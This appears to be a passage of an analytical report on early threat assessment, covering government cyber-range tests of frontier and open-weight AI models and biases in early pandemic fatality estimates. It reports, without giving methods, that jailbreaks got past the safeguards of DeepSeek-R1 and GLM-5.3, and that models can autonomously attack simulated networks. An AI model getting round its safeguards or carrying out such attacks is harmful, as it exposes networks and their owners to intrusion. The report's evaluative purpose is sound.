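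AISI gave conventional advice to install updates promptly, control access, configure systems securely and keep thorough logs. These measures help against any attacker, so organizations did not need to wait for a more exact assessment before adopting them.

Journalists interpreted the results differently. The Spectator Australia wrote that AISI had "swept away the sceptics' suspicions." UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* described a more nuanced picture than the hype implied. AISI's own summary is consistent with both views, since it reported "continued improvement" on the hacking challenges but "significant improvement" on the simulated attacks.

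### What ten attempts can show

Three successes in ten attempts suggest a success rate of 30%, but the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, three or more successes would still occur in about one in 40 such tests, and if it were 65%, three or fewer would be equally rare.

The comparison with Opus 4.6 alone is weak evidence that Mythos is more capable. Opus 4.6 also had ten attempts, and its zero successes are compatible with any success rate up to 31%. If the two models were equally good, there would still be about an 11% chance that all three successes went to Mythos.

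Most of Mythos Preview's six-step lead over Opus 4.6 came from the three attempts it completed, so the average number of steps adds only limited evidence beyond those completions. Its ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total, and the three completed attempts account for 96 of these. The other seven averaged about 18, not far above Opus 4.6's average of 16. A little bad luck in the three completed attempts would have removed much of the lead.

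Comparing Mythos with all the older models gives much stronger evidence. AISI had given six of them a total of 40 attempts with the same token budget, and none had finished. If Mythos had been no better than the rest, the chance of all three successes falling among its ten attempts would have been less than 1%. AISI therefore had good evidence that Mythos was better than earlier models, but only a rough idea of how often it would succeed.

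A rough idea is enough for some decisions. An attacker whose model succeeds only 7% of the time has about an even chance of at least one success in ten tries, if nobody notices the failures.

### An early checkpoint

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported considerably better results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training). The 95% ranges in the table are based on the number of attempts.

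| Published in 2026 | Model | Completed The Last Ones | 95% range | Completed Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 13 | Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7%–65% | Never |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26%–88% | 3 of 10 |
| May | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7%–65% | Never |

The improvement from three completions to six could easily be luck. If both checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least that much nearly one time in five. The three completions of Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, make a real improvement more likely.

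The two checkpoints caused a lot of confusion. AISI's April post referred only to "Mythos Preview", although the system card had mentioned an early snapshot. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that Anthropic had given the stronger version to Glasswing participants on April 7. AISI's figures therefore already understated the capabilities of the model in use on the day AISI published them.

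The early version of Mythos scored about the same as GPT-5.5, so people who argued that Mythos was no better were often right about that version. Both models also scored near the maximum on many of the available tests, which hid the difference between GPT-5.5 and the later version.

For its May results, AISI tested a later checkpoint of Mythos. Its point was that a model's abilities can change noticeably between versions with the same name. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reported the results as a sign that Mythos was "already improving on its own," which AISI had not found.

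### Measuring the jump against a trend

AISI tracks the trend in hacking ability with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would take. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The first rate multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8 each year, and the second by about 5.9. Mythos and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded the faster trend.

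AISI could not say by how much, because its tasks were too easy. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos solved all six every time, even though AISI had limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. AISI had also timed people on only a little over a third of the tasks, so most of the human times were experts' guesses.

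Epoch AI's analysts published a more precise estimate in June. They combined about fifteen sets of cybersecurity tests into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview reached a level in April that the trend would have reached around November, which put it about seven months ahead, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of one to five.

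### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Most of the tests in Epoch AI's index measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. An attacker also has to find the flaw. Anthropic had claimed a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws, but the evidence is much stronger for exploiting them.

According to Mosk, Mythos scored 57.2 in one test with 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1. The score reflects how far each model got toward taking full control.

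Anthropic ran a similar test on an old version of the Firefox browser. Its engineers gave Mythos crashes that Opus 4.6 had discovered and asked it to turn them into working attacks. Opus 4.6 had managed this only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so reliably. Nearly all of Mythos's successes used the same two flaws, so the 250 trials were less informative than their number suggests. The engineers therefore reran the test without those two flaws, and Mythos still did better than the older models. The test also left out some of the browser's normal protections.

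Epoch AI had no comparable test for finding flaws, so it relied on the number of flaws that companies disclosed. Across 21 large organizations, the number of serious flaws disclosed was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Some of this increase may reflect more searching rather than a better model. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, and companies might have found many of the same flaws with older models if they had searched as hard. Epoch AI therefore left open how much better Mythos was at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

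### The skeptics' evidence

The best-known disappointing result came from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer, saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

Epoch AI took this as a sign that earlier AI tools were already very good at finding flaws. Curl may also have had so few flaws left that even a far better model would have found little. The curl result is a reason not to expect thousands of discoveries everywhere, but it is a poor measure of the difference between Mythos and its predecessors.

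A startup called AISLE claimed that even some small, freely available models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This suggests that Mythos was less exceptional than it seemed, although recognizing a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

False alarms were a practical problem because someone has to check every report. The security company Palo Alto Networks found that about 30% of the reports from Mythos and two other models were wrong, though the rate fell after it gave the models more information about its systems. Cisco, the network equipment maker, warned that advanced models make so many plausible but false claims that their output is worthless without review. Axios reported that XBOW, which sells automated security testing, thought Mythos was extremely powerful at examining source code but less good at confirming that an attack would work.

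Other users were more impressed. Palo Alto Networks used the Anthropic and OpenAI models to find 75 flaws, compared with the five to ten it usually finds in a month. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos as good as elite security researchers, although the model had not discovered any new kinds of flaw. Cloudflare's engineers said Mythos raised few false alarms. Lee Klarich, Palo Alto Networks' chief product officer, said the need for human experts is little comfort because skilled attackers already have that expertise.

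The British government's experience supports the view that older models were already useful. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a case study of a project led by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes how staff from nine public bodies spent a month searching government code with advanced models. They reported 407 findings, some critical, for £13,000 in usage fees. According to the case study, the choice of model mattered less than how people used it, and many models close to the frontier were about equally good at scanning code. It also describes test scores as a limited guide to real-world use.

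### Did access help defenders?

Mosk compared the companies in Project Glasswing with Chinese and Russian technology companies, which Anthropic's rules excluded. Before 2026, the numbers of flaws the two groups disclosed followed similar patterns. Afterward, the Glasswing companies more than doubled their disclosures relative to the others, an increase of about 36 flaws per company per month. They also took no longer than before to fix reported flaws.

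The comparison group had AI tools too, so the study measures the benefit of Mythos over weaker models. But it cannot separate the effect of the model's skill from that of the money and attention that came with it, a problem Epoch AI also faced. Anthropic also chose the participants, and Chinese companies follow different disclosure rules. Mosk tested for a change in Chinese disclosure practices around the launch and found none.

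Publishing so many flaws could have helped attackers, but Mosk found no sign of this. Attackers exploited the same number of the Glasswing companies' flaws within a month of disclosure as before, even though the companies disclosed more than twice as many. The share exploited therefore fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%. These figures are better evidence that the extra disclosures did no harm than that attacks became less common.

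The study cannot show whether Anthropic was right to restrict the model, because few attackers had access to it. As with Log4Shell, the precautions made the original warning harder to check.

### Zero Energy

In April, AISI warned that its tests would soon be too easy. It then built harder ranges with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with stronger protections. The designers planted a series of weaknesses leading to full control in The Last Ones, but not in Zero Energy, so a model there has to find a route they overlooked.

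Two OpenAI models have since solved it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and that an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

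Twelve attempts are enough for a clear conclusion when the results are this one-sided. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, which puts its true success rate above about 74%, a much tighter estimate than the range of 7% to 65% for Mythos in April. The older model's failures also show that the task was not trivial.

AISI ran these tests with the models' safeguards against hacking turned off, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The results therefore show what the models can do, but safeguards would make the public versions harder for ordinary users to use this way. AISI did not include Mythos Preview in this round, so its performance on a network like this remains unknown.

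*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the range to resist AI models "for a lot longer". *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organizations to reassess their resilience now. Because GPT-6.2 Astra already succeeds every time, AISI will need a harder range to measure how much better the next model is.

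## DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3: assessing models after their weights are public

Anthropic decided who could test Mythos Preview and who could use it afterward. A developer that publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters) permanently gives up that control.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a company keeps control of a model by running it on its own computers, where it can watch for misuse, ban users, improve safeguards and withdraw the model. People who download the weights can copy the model, train it to stop refusing harmful requests, and run it without monitoring. An assessment that starts after the weights are public is too late to inform the decision to release them.

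### DeepSeek-R1's first week

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, then one of the best reasoning models available to the public. It reported scores of 71.5% for R1 and 75.7% for o1 on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and 49.2% for R1 and 48.9% for o1 on SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real software bugs.

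The claim about cost got the most attention. A month earlier, DeepSeek had reported that it trained V3, the model underlying R1, in 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per hour. Many news stories gave this as the cost of R1, but it covered only V3's final training run, not earlier research and experiments or the extra training that turned V3 into R1.

On January 27, the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17% of its market value, or nearly $600 billion, as investors feared that cheap training would reduce demand for chips. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. Three days later, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The order applied to DeepSeek's own app but could not affect copies of the model that other people were running.

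Outsiders could check R1's abilities within days of its release. By January 24, it was roughly level with o1 on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. On January 31, Cisco researchers reported that an automated method for bypassing R1's refusals had worked on all 50 harmful requests they tried.

They could check only whether the cost claim was plausible. The published model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token. DeepSeek said it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. Over the reported 2.788 million chip-hours, that is about 330 trillion calculations per second per chip. This is a third of the chip's rated speed at a common training precision, which is reasonable for a well-run training job. But the token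 and chip-hour counts came from DeepSeek, and nobody can determine either from the weights.

The number of chips was just as hard to check. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, chips Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of the more powerful H100s. Both claims could be true, since a company can own far more chips than it uses for one training run.

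Testers also could not establish whether DeepSeek had trained its models on the output of OpenAI's models, as OpenAI suspected. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek's later explanation that some web pages it collected contained many answers from OpenAI models, but that it had not intentionally added such text in the final phase of V3's initial training. DeepSeek is the only source for both this explanation and its September 2025 statement that R1's extra training cost $294,000.

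### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI published its evaluation of R1 and two later DeepSeek models on September 30, 2025, 253 days after R1's release. It described the work as a response to the July 2025 AI Action Plan, so much of the delay probably came before testing began.

The table compares DeepSeek's own figures for R1 with the scores that CAISI listed in a later evaluation.

| Test | R1, according to DeepSeek | R1, according to CAISI | GPT-5, according to CAISI |
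|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | 71.5% | 72.6% | 86.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 49.2% | 25.4% | 63.0% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | — | 16.7% | 73.5% |

CAISI's testers closely reproduced DeepSeek's reported science score but got only about half its reported score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software. Some of that difference probably comes from the test setup, since CAISI has noted that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators'. R1 was also far weaker at hacking than at answering questions. Chatbot Arena's voters could not have found this, because they judged conversations rather than long technical tasks.

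The evaluation did not refute DeepSeek's January claim, because it left out o1 and compared R1 with newer models such as GPT-5, released in August. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described DeepSeek as "trailing far behind." That description fits the hacking results better than those on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, where DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 89.0% and GPT-5 scored 89.8%.

CAISI also examined the cost of using the models, but not of training them. One American model did comparable work for 35% less than V3.1, on average. The training cost, which had alarmed investors in January, remained unverified.

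Cisco's early finding about safeguards held up better. Using a common jailbreaking technique, CAISI's testers got an updated version of R1 to respond to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

### Kimi K3: tested before the weights came out

The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as an online service on July 16, 2026, and promised to publish its weights by July 27. Early opinions differed. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* quotes analyst Max Weinbach, who called K3 a "good model" but thought OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna was better and cheaper.

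The British and American testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, seven days after K3's launch and four days before Moonshot released the weights. The evaluators could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. They estimated K3's overall hacking ability from a single set of 41 tasks, so that estimate is less certain than those for other models.

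They also used The Last Ones, the simulated company network on which AISI had tested Mythos Preview.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Completed the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Most cyber-capable US models | 28.5 | Up to 7 of 10 attempts |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 attempts |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | — |

One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. K3's average number of steps is more informative, and it is close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16.

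A single success was enough for the evaluators to conclude that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access. AISI had reached the same conclusion about Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic had not released that model to the public, but 111 days after its announcement, anyone could download K3.

K3 was much weaker at writing exploits. On the 41 tasks, which use known flaws in Google's Chrome browser, it scored 32% through partial credit, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never ran code of its choice on the target. The leading models did so on an average of 20 tasks, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

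K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The evaluators had turned off the American models' safeguards to measure what the models could do, so the comparison understates how much more help an attacker would get from K3 than from their public versions.

The evaluation did not explain why K3 was weaker. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested distillation, or training a model on another model's output, as a cause. A distilled model might imitate good answers without acquiring all the skill behind them. This is a hypothesis, and K3's scores would look much the same if Moonshot had given it less training in hacking.

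Once the weights were available, outsiders could run tests that the hosted service had not allowed. For *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular ran its own copy of the model in tests that included open-ended searches for flaws in real targets. It found K3 strong on short technical tasks and particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack.

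Few people have the hardware to repeat this at home. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). An Nvidia H200, one of the chips on which CAISI ran a DeepSeek model, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so loading K3 takes at least 12 of them.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding an earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight model, then counting the months between their releases. In July 2026 it estimated that the lag in hacking ability was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

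The result depends heavily on which tests are used. The table shows several estimates for two models, including one based on tests DeepSeek itself chose.

| Open-weight model | Tests | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's 70 short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI's 70 short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
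| DeepSeek V4 Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's tests in five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own selection | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |

CAISI's figure for V4 Pro is more credible than DeepSeek's. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made the model look bad, and some of the tests were not public. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond to make sure it was running the model correctly.

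Early private tests of GLM-5.2 also gave more favorable results than government tests. Nine days after the model's release, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the companies Graphistry and Semgrep had found it on par with leading American models. They tested how well it investigated attacks and found flaws, while AISI's ranges test whether a model can carry out an attack. The early results may have been accurate for the tasks they covered.

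AISI's figures may slightly overstate the lag, because its staff made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models. AISI also warned that the lag might not predict when such models would match the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, reports that the lag has since "broadly held". Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October and released its weights in November. On three new ranges, the model performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro succeeded in three of ten attempts on one of these ranges and Mythos 5 in two. So few attempts could easily hide a modest difference. Faisal's lag of about four and a half months is measured up to K3.1 Pro's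 launch, and the lag up to the release of its weights is longer.

Moonshot said in October that it had reduced K3.1 Pro's offensive hacking abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). But AISI found that the model refused none of its tasks. The reduction may have been small, or may have mainly affected skills that AISI did not test, such as writing exploits.

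### Did public weights make assessment faster?

The only one of these five assessments to appear within a week was the one that came out before the weights did.

| Model | Launch | Assessment published | Days from launch | Days from release of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 20, 2025 | September 30, 2025 | 253 | 253 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 6, 2025 | December 12, 2025 | 36 | 36 |
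| GLM-5.2 | June 16, 2026 | July 17, 2026 | 31 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | July 23, 2026 | 7 | −4 |
| GLM-5.3 | August 14, 2026 | September 17, 2026 | 34 | About 20 |

Ready-made tests probably helped more than public weights did. AISI and CAISI already had other models' scores on both of their K3 tests, so they could compare K3 with those models as soon as they had its results. Their assessment was also narrower, covering only hacking, whereas the NIST assessment of GLM-5.2 also covered general ability, biological questions and resistance to hijacking.

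Launching a model online before releasing its weights leaves time for an assessment to influence the release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. CAISI's assessment appeared about 20 days after that period ended. Researchers at Anthropic, a competitor, then found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). By then, Z.ai could no longer fix the copies that people had downloaded.

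Public weights help answer the question of severity more than the other five, because many teams can run different tests and check one another's results. The weights also show a model's structure, which partly answers the question of what it is, but they don't show what data it was trained on or how much money was spent on it.

Public weights make a model's reach harder to measure. Download counts give some indication. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, and that Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads in its first month as R1 had. But these counts miss copies that people pass on privately, and they do not show how people use the model.

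If the lag holds, abilities that only closed models have today will be in downloadable models within about half a year. Nobody can withdraw those models once they are released, so the main remedy left is for defenders to secure their systems before then.

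## Why first-week estimates err, and in which direction

Early estimates have both overstated and understated threats. American officials believed that the Unit 4 fuel pool had drained when it still held meters of water, while AISI underestimated what Mythos Preview could do because it had tested an early checkpoint. Many such errors have causes that bias estimates in a predictable direction. Epidemiologists have analyzed these biases most fully for the fatality ratio, the share of infected people who die, because two large errors distort it in opposite directions at once.

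### Why a fatality ratio can be too low and then too high

Dividing the deaths so far by the cases so far gives a rough estimate of how deadly a disease is. While an epidemic is growing, many people who will die have not died yet, which lowers the estimate. But many people with mild infections never get tested, so they are missing from the case count, and this raises the estimate. Whether it ends up too low or too high depends on which error is larger.

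Suppose a virus kills 1% of the people it infects, always 14 days after infection. Infections double every three days. Laboratories immediately detect one in ten infections, and they detect every death.

On the day total infections reach one million, laboratories have found 100,000 cases. Anyone who has died by then caught the virus at least 14 days earlier. Fourteen days is 4.67 doublings, so total infections at that time were one million divided by 2^4.67, or roughly 39,400. Of those people, 1%, or 394, have died. Dividing 394 deaths by 100,000 cases gives a fatality rate of 0.39%, less than half the true rate of 1%.

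Once the epidemic is over, every death has occurred and the delay no longer matters. Deaths are then 1% of infections, but laboratories have counted only a tenth of the infections, so the ratio is 10%, ten times the true figure. In general:

early ratio = true fatality × (share of deaths detected ÷ share of infections detected) ÷ 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

The table applies this formula to the same virus at different rates of growth.

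| Doubling time | Growth in infections over 14 days | Deaths divided by detected cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 128-fold | 0.08% |
| 3 days | 25-fold | 0.4% |
| 4.2 days | 10-fold | 1% |
| 7 days | 4-fold | 2.5% |
| 14 days | 2-fold | 5% |
| Epidemic over | None | 10% |

At a doubling time of 4.2 days the two errors cancel out, so the simple ratio happens to be right. As the epidemic slows, the ratio rises even though the virus has not changed. A similar rise during the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a severe lung disease, made people worry that the virus was becoming more dangerous (Garske, Legrand and colleagues, 2009, *Assessing the severity of the novel influenza A/H1N1 pandemic*).

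This can distort policy. *The Time Required to Estimate the Case Fatality Ratio of Influenza* describes an American severity index that recommended a full set of measures, including household quarantine and social distancing, if estimated fatality exceeded 2%. The invented virus has a fatality of 1%, but its simple ratio would pass 2% when the doubling time lengthened to about six days. Officials would then impose the full set of measures just as the epidemic was slowing.

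The formula assumes that everyone who dies does so after the same delay. Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues (2015) give the same rule in *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* and call it a heuristic for this reason. Nishiura, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2009) derived a version for delays that vary in *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases*. If the invented virus killed people after 14 days on average, but with as much variation as they assumed for influenza, the early ratio would be about 1.4% instead of 0.4%, which is too high rather than too low. The ratio rises because some patients die within days, and a fast-growing epidemic has so many recent infections that these quick deaths add up.

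### The 2009 influenza pandemic

In April 2009, laboratories identified a new H1N1 influenza virus in Mexico and the United States. The first Mexican reports were alarming. *Biological, social, and healthcare factors for death due to influenza A(H1N1)* describes 47 cases of severe pneumonia in March and April, of which 12 (26%) were fatal. But doctors had noticed these patients because they were so ill.

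Fraser, Donnelly and colleagues avoided this problem in *Pandemic potential of a strain of influenza A (H1N1)* by estimating how many people in Mexico had caught the virus, including those no laboratory had tested. Using data available on April 30, three days after WHO first raised its pandemic alert level, they estimated 23,000 infections (range 6,000 to 32,000) and a fatality ratio of 0.4% (range 0.3% to 1.8%). An outbreak in the small community of La Gloria had killed nobody, which gave an upper bound of 0.6% on the fatality ratio. They judged the virus less severe than the 1918 pandemic strain but comparable to the 1957 strain.

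The estimate of infections came partly from cases among foreign visitors. Tourists share the local risk for a few days, then go home to countries where doctors are looking for even mild cases. Lipsitch, Lajous and colleagues (2009), in *Use of Cumulative Incidence of Novel Influenza A/H1N1 in Foreign Travelers*, made a similar calculation with data from about a week later. They counted 283 infected visitors from four countries. In total, visitors from those countries spent about 2.4 million days in Mexico during April. Mexico's 107 million residents spent 3.2 billion days there, so the same daily risk would give about 375,000 infections. Under less favorable assumptions the figure was 113,000.

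The higher figure was more than ten times that of Fraser and colleagues. The extra week of data probably accounted for a factor of two to eight. Differences in travel data accounted for another factor of about three, largely because one team assumed the average visit lasted nine days and the other 3.5. A longer visit implies a lower daily risk and therefore fewer infections among residents, so an uncertain tourism statistic could more than double the estimated fatality of a virus.

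Even 375,000 was probably too low, because doctors missed mild cases among travelers too. At one New York school, more than 1,000 people had flu-like symptoms while laboratories identified 74 confirmed or probable cases.

In July, Garske and colleagues warned against reading too much into the official counts of nearly 100,000 cases and 429 deaths. They thought the true fatality ratio could be considerably lower than the apparent 0.5% once mild cases were included. The reported ratio was still rising in some countries, including Argentina, where deaths went from 2.2% to 5.9% of reported cases during July, according to *An Analysis of 332 Fatalities Infected with Pandemic 2009 Influenza A (H1N1)*. Officials initially attributed the high mortality to the way cases were counted, but some worried that the disease was behaving differently there.

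Records from Milwaukee show how a change in testing can produce such a rise. Presanis, De Angelis and colleagues (2009), in *The Severity of Pandemic H1N1 Influenza in the United States*, found that about 3% of the city's confirmed patients were hospitalized up to May 20, and 6% to 8% in the following weeks. They concluded that the city had begun testing fewer people with mild illness.

The team then estimated the American fatality ratio in two ways. One method multiplied a series of proportions: about half of people with symptoms saw a doctor, 2.9% of those went to hospital, and 2.7% of hospital patients died. Adding deaths outside hospitals gave a ratio of 0.048%. The other method divided New York's deaths by the number of people who reported flu-like illness in a telephone survey, which gave 0.007%. People tend to over-report such illness, so the team treated this as a lower bound.

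The most complete count of infections came from blood samples, since people who have caught a virus usually carry antibodies even if they never felt ill. In *Estimating age-specific cumulative incidence for the 2009 influenza pandemic*, Van Kerkhove, Hirve and colleagues combined surveys from 19 countries and found that about 24% of people had caught the virus in its first year. Together with estimates of total deaths, this suggested a fatality ratio of about 0.02%.

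| Source | Deaths as a share of | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fraser and colleagues, data to April 30 | Estimated infections in Mexico | 0.4% (0.3%–1.8%) |
| Nishiura and colleagues, data to May 1 | Confirmed US cases, adjusted for delay | 1.23% (0.21%–3.76%) |
| Garske and colleagues, data to July 10 | Reported cases worldwide, unadjusted | About 0.5% |
| Presanis and colleagues, data to July | Americans with symptoms | 0.048% or 0.007% |
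| Van Kerkhove and colleagues, first year | Infections in many countries | About 0.02% |

By the last measure, the first estimate from Mexico was about 20 times too high, and even the bottom of its range was 15 times too high. Some of the difference may be real. *Impact of antiviral treatment and hospital admission delay on risk of death* suggests that patients in other countries may have died less often partly because more of them received antiviral drugs. But most of the difference probably came from uncounted infections. Fraser and colleagues were right that this pandemic was less severe than the one in 1918, which was the most important point for planning.

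Correcting only one of two opposing errors can make an estimate worse, as the American estimate of 1.23% shows. Two of 399 confirmed patients had died, or 0.50%. Nishiura and colleagues calculated that only about 41% of the eventual deaths among those patients would have occurred by then, and dividing 0.50% by 0.41 gives roughly 1.23%. They presented this as an estimate for confirmed cases, and it is sound as one. But as an estimate of the risk for an infected person, it was further from the truth than the uncorrected 0.50%.

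The virus was less deadly to each infected person than it first appeared, but the official count of deaths was far too low. Countries reported about 18,500 deaths to WHO over the whole pandemic. *The association between socioeconomic status and pandemic influenza* lists a global estimate of 123,000 to 203,000 deaths for the last nine months of 2009 alone.

### Early estimates for COVID-19

On March 3, 2020, WHO's director-general said that 3.4% of reported COVID-19 patients (3,110 of 90,893) had died. In late January, the same calculation had given about 2%. Scientists explained both errors in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to WHO Director-General's comments*. John Edmunds, an epidemiologist at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, said that anyone who divides reported deaths by reported cases "will almost certainly get the wrong answer" unless the errors happen to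 cancel.

Christl Donnelly, who had worked on the Mexican estimate in 2009, said her team's figure for all infections was 1%. Paul Hunter, a professor of medicine, considered 1% to 2% reasonable. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist in Edinburgh, mentioned disputed studies suggesting that 3.4% was about ten times too high.

*Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* (2022) later estimated a median ratio of 0.47% across countries in April 2020. The ratio varied more than 30-fold between countries, mainly because their populations differed in age. It was about 0.06% for 30-year-olds, 1% for 60-year-olds and 20% for 90-year-olds. The paper cites an earlier estimate of 1.15% for a population with the age structure of a typical rich country and 0.23% for that of a typical poor one. Donnelly's estimate of 1% was therefore very accurate for a country like Britain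 but several times too high for many younger populations.

The fatality ratio is also easier to estimate for a deadlier disease. Garske and colleagues calculated how many patients researchers would need to follow to estimate it to within about 50%. They would need 3,200 patients if the true ratio were 0.5% and 8,000 if it were 0.2%, which works out to 16 deaths in each case. Requiring the same 16 deaths, they would need only 1,600 patients at a ratio of 1%, but 80,000 at 0.02%.

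### Looking first where growth is fastest

Investigators usually start where a threat is growing fastest or doing the most damage. Estimates from those places tend to be too high for other places, partly because the places differ and partly because of chance.

Suppose an infection is growing at a rate of 0.14 per day in each of 20 provinces, so that cases double every five days. Case numbers are small, so each province's measured rate is typically off by about 0.04. On average, the highest of the 20 measured rates will be about 0.215, which implies a doubling time of 3.2 days. Investigators who began in that province would see their estimate fall as they gathered more data, even though the true rate had not changed. This effect may partly explain why Omicron's estimated doubling time was shorter in Gauteng than in southern Africa as a whole.

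The choice of tests can have the same effect. The tests DeepSeek chose made its V4 Pro model look much closer to the leading closed models than CAISI's tests did.

First-week estimates of how far a virus has spread tend to be too low, because laboratories can find it only where they are testing for it. The first map of an outbreak therefore shows its minimum extent. Omicron, for example, was already spreading in Britain before laboratories there had found a case.

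### Shared sources and fixed explanations

Agreement among experts makes an estimate seem more reliable, but it is weaker evidence if they all used the same data. Suppose ten experts make estimates with errors of the same typical size. If the errors are independent, averaging the estimates reduces the typical error by about 68%. If half the variance of each error comes from a source they all share, averaging reduces it by only 26%, slightly less than averaging two independent estimates would.

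In the first weeks of the 2009 pandemic, there were too few deaths to measure how long patients took to die, so Nishiura and colleagues used an average of nine days from historical data. When they tried averages from six to 14 days and different amounts of variation, their estimate of the American fatality rate ranged from 0.81% to 4.48%. Other teams using the same nine-day average would have repeated any error in it, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation. Relying on shared data can bias estimates in either direction, but it consistently makes experts too confident.

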